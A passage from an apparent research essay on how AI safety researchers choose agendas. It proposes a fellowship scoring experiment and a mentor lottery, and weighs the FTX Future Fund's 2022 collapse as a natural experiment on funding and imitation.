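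One cohort would be too small. Suppose first scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, and second scores vary by about 2 points for reasons unrelated to what fellows saw. A cohort of 100 would then reliably detect an effect on any one agenda only if it were at least about 0.7 points for each point shown. Five cohorts would lower that minimum to about 0.3.

The mentor lottery would measure a different kind of influence. It would randomly assign fellows who are willing to work with either an interpretability mentor or a control mentor, so any systematic difference between the two groups six months later would come from the mentors and the work. Mentors pass on knowledge as well as enthusiasm, and the predictions in the last step help distinguish their effects.

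| Fellows with an interpretability mentor, compared with similar fellows who drew another mentor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Score interpretability higher and predict its results better | They learned things that favour the agenda |
| Score interpretability higher but predict its results no better | They adopted their mentor's opinion |
| Score interpretability lower but predict its results better | They learned things that count against the agenda |

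These explanations are likely but not certain, because a fellow might learn a lot about an agenda's long-term value without getting better at predicting its next experiment.

Many fellows will have read LessWrong for years before they apply, so even their first scores will partly reflect other people's opinions. Writing down a score may also make them reluctant to change it, which would hide some of the influence. The programme could check for this reluctance by skipping the first scoring for a random quarter of the fellows. Even a perfect result would not explain why the people who founded an agenda chose it, because it would describe only newcomers.

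### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A fellowship experiment would take years, but a past event might serve as a natural experiment. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which ended the FTX Future Fund nine months after its launch. The itemised grants discussed earlier show that the fund had disbursed about $18.7 million for AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates about $32 million by August, and adds that recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX as a whole had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, including $500 million to Anthropic.

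When FTX collapsed, its Future Fund's grantees lost their funding for reasons unrelated to the merits of their agendas. A study could compare them with similar researchers who had other funders, counting how many in each group were still working on the same agenda two years later. If 80 percent of the other researchers had stayed but only 60 percent of the grantees had, the loss of funding would have led about 20 in every 100 grantees to leave their agendas.

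That result would show how much researchers depend on money, not how much they imitate each other. A researcher who copied her friends and one who chose her agenda after months of reading both need a salary, so either might leave when a grant disappears. The collapse changed what people could afford to work on but gave them almost no information about which agendas their colleagues preferred. To measure imitation, a study has to change what people know about others' choices and leave their money alone. The fellowship proposal does this when it shows fellows each other's scores.

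A more ambitious study might test whether researchers who had lost nothing themselves followed colleagues who left an agenda for lack of money. This would measure imitation only if FTX's collapse affected these researchers solely through their colleagues' departures, but it also affected them in other ways. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had raised its standards for grants meant to protect the long-term future. Only 40 to 70 percent of its recent spending on such grants would have met the new standard. The reasons included the loss of FTX's money, a fall in Meta's share price and growth in the number of people seeking grants. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, which gave everyone a new reason to change direction.

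Even the effect of money is hard to measure. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited researchers who had lost FTX money to apply for replacement grants. It planned to judge them by the same standard as its other applicants, with some allowance for continuity. The researchers who remained unfunded were therefore more likely to be ones whose work it rated lower, so comparing them with everyone else would not separate the effect of losing money from that of having less promising work. The study should follow everyone who lost a Future Fund grant, including those who found new money.

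The recipients were also few and varied. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists $5 million for Ought to build a research tool called Elicit, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, and $30,000 for robustness prizes. By June 2022 the fund had made 76 grants and investments in AI, or about six for each of a dozen agendas. A 20-point gap between groups of six could easily be due to chance.

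The fund had also begun an experiment that might have been more informative. Partly at random, it gave more than 100 people their own budgets for making grants and had more than 60 others recommend grants for its approval. If the people with budgets had supported a wider range of agendas than the recommenders, this would suggest that central approval narrows the field. FTX collapsed within weeks of the trial's planned end, but anyone who still has the assignment records could make the comparison.
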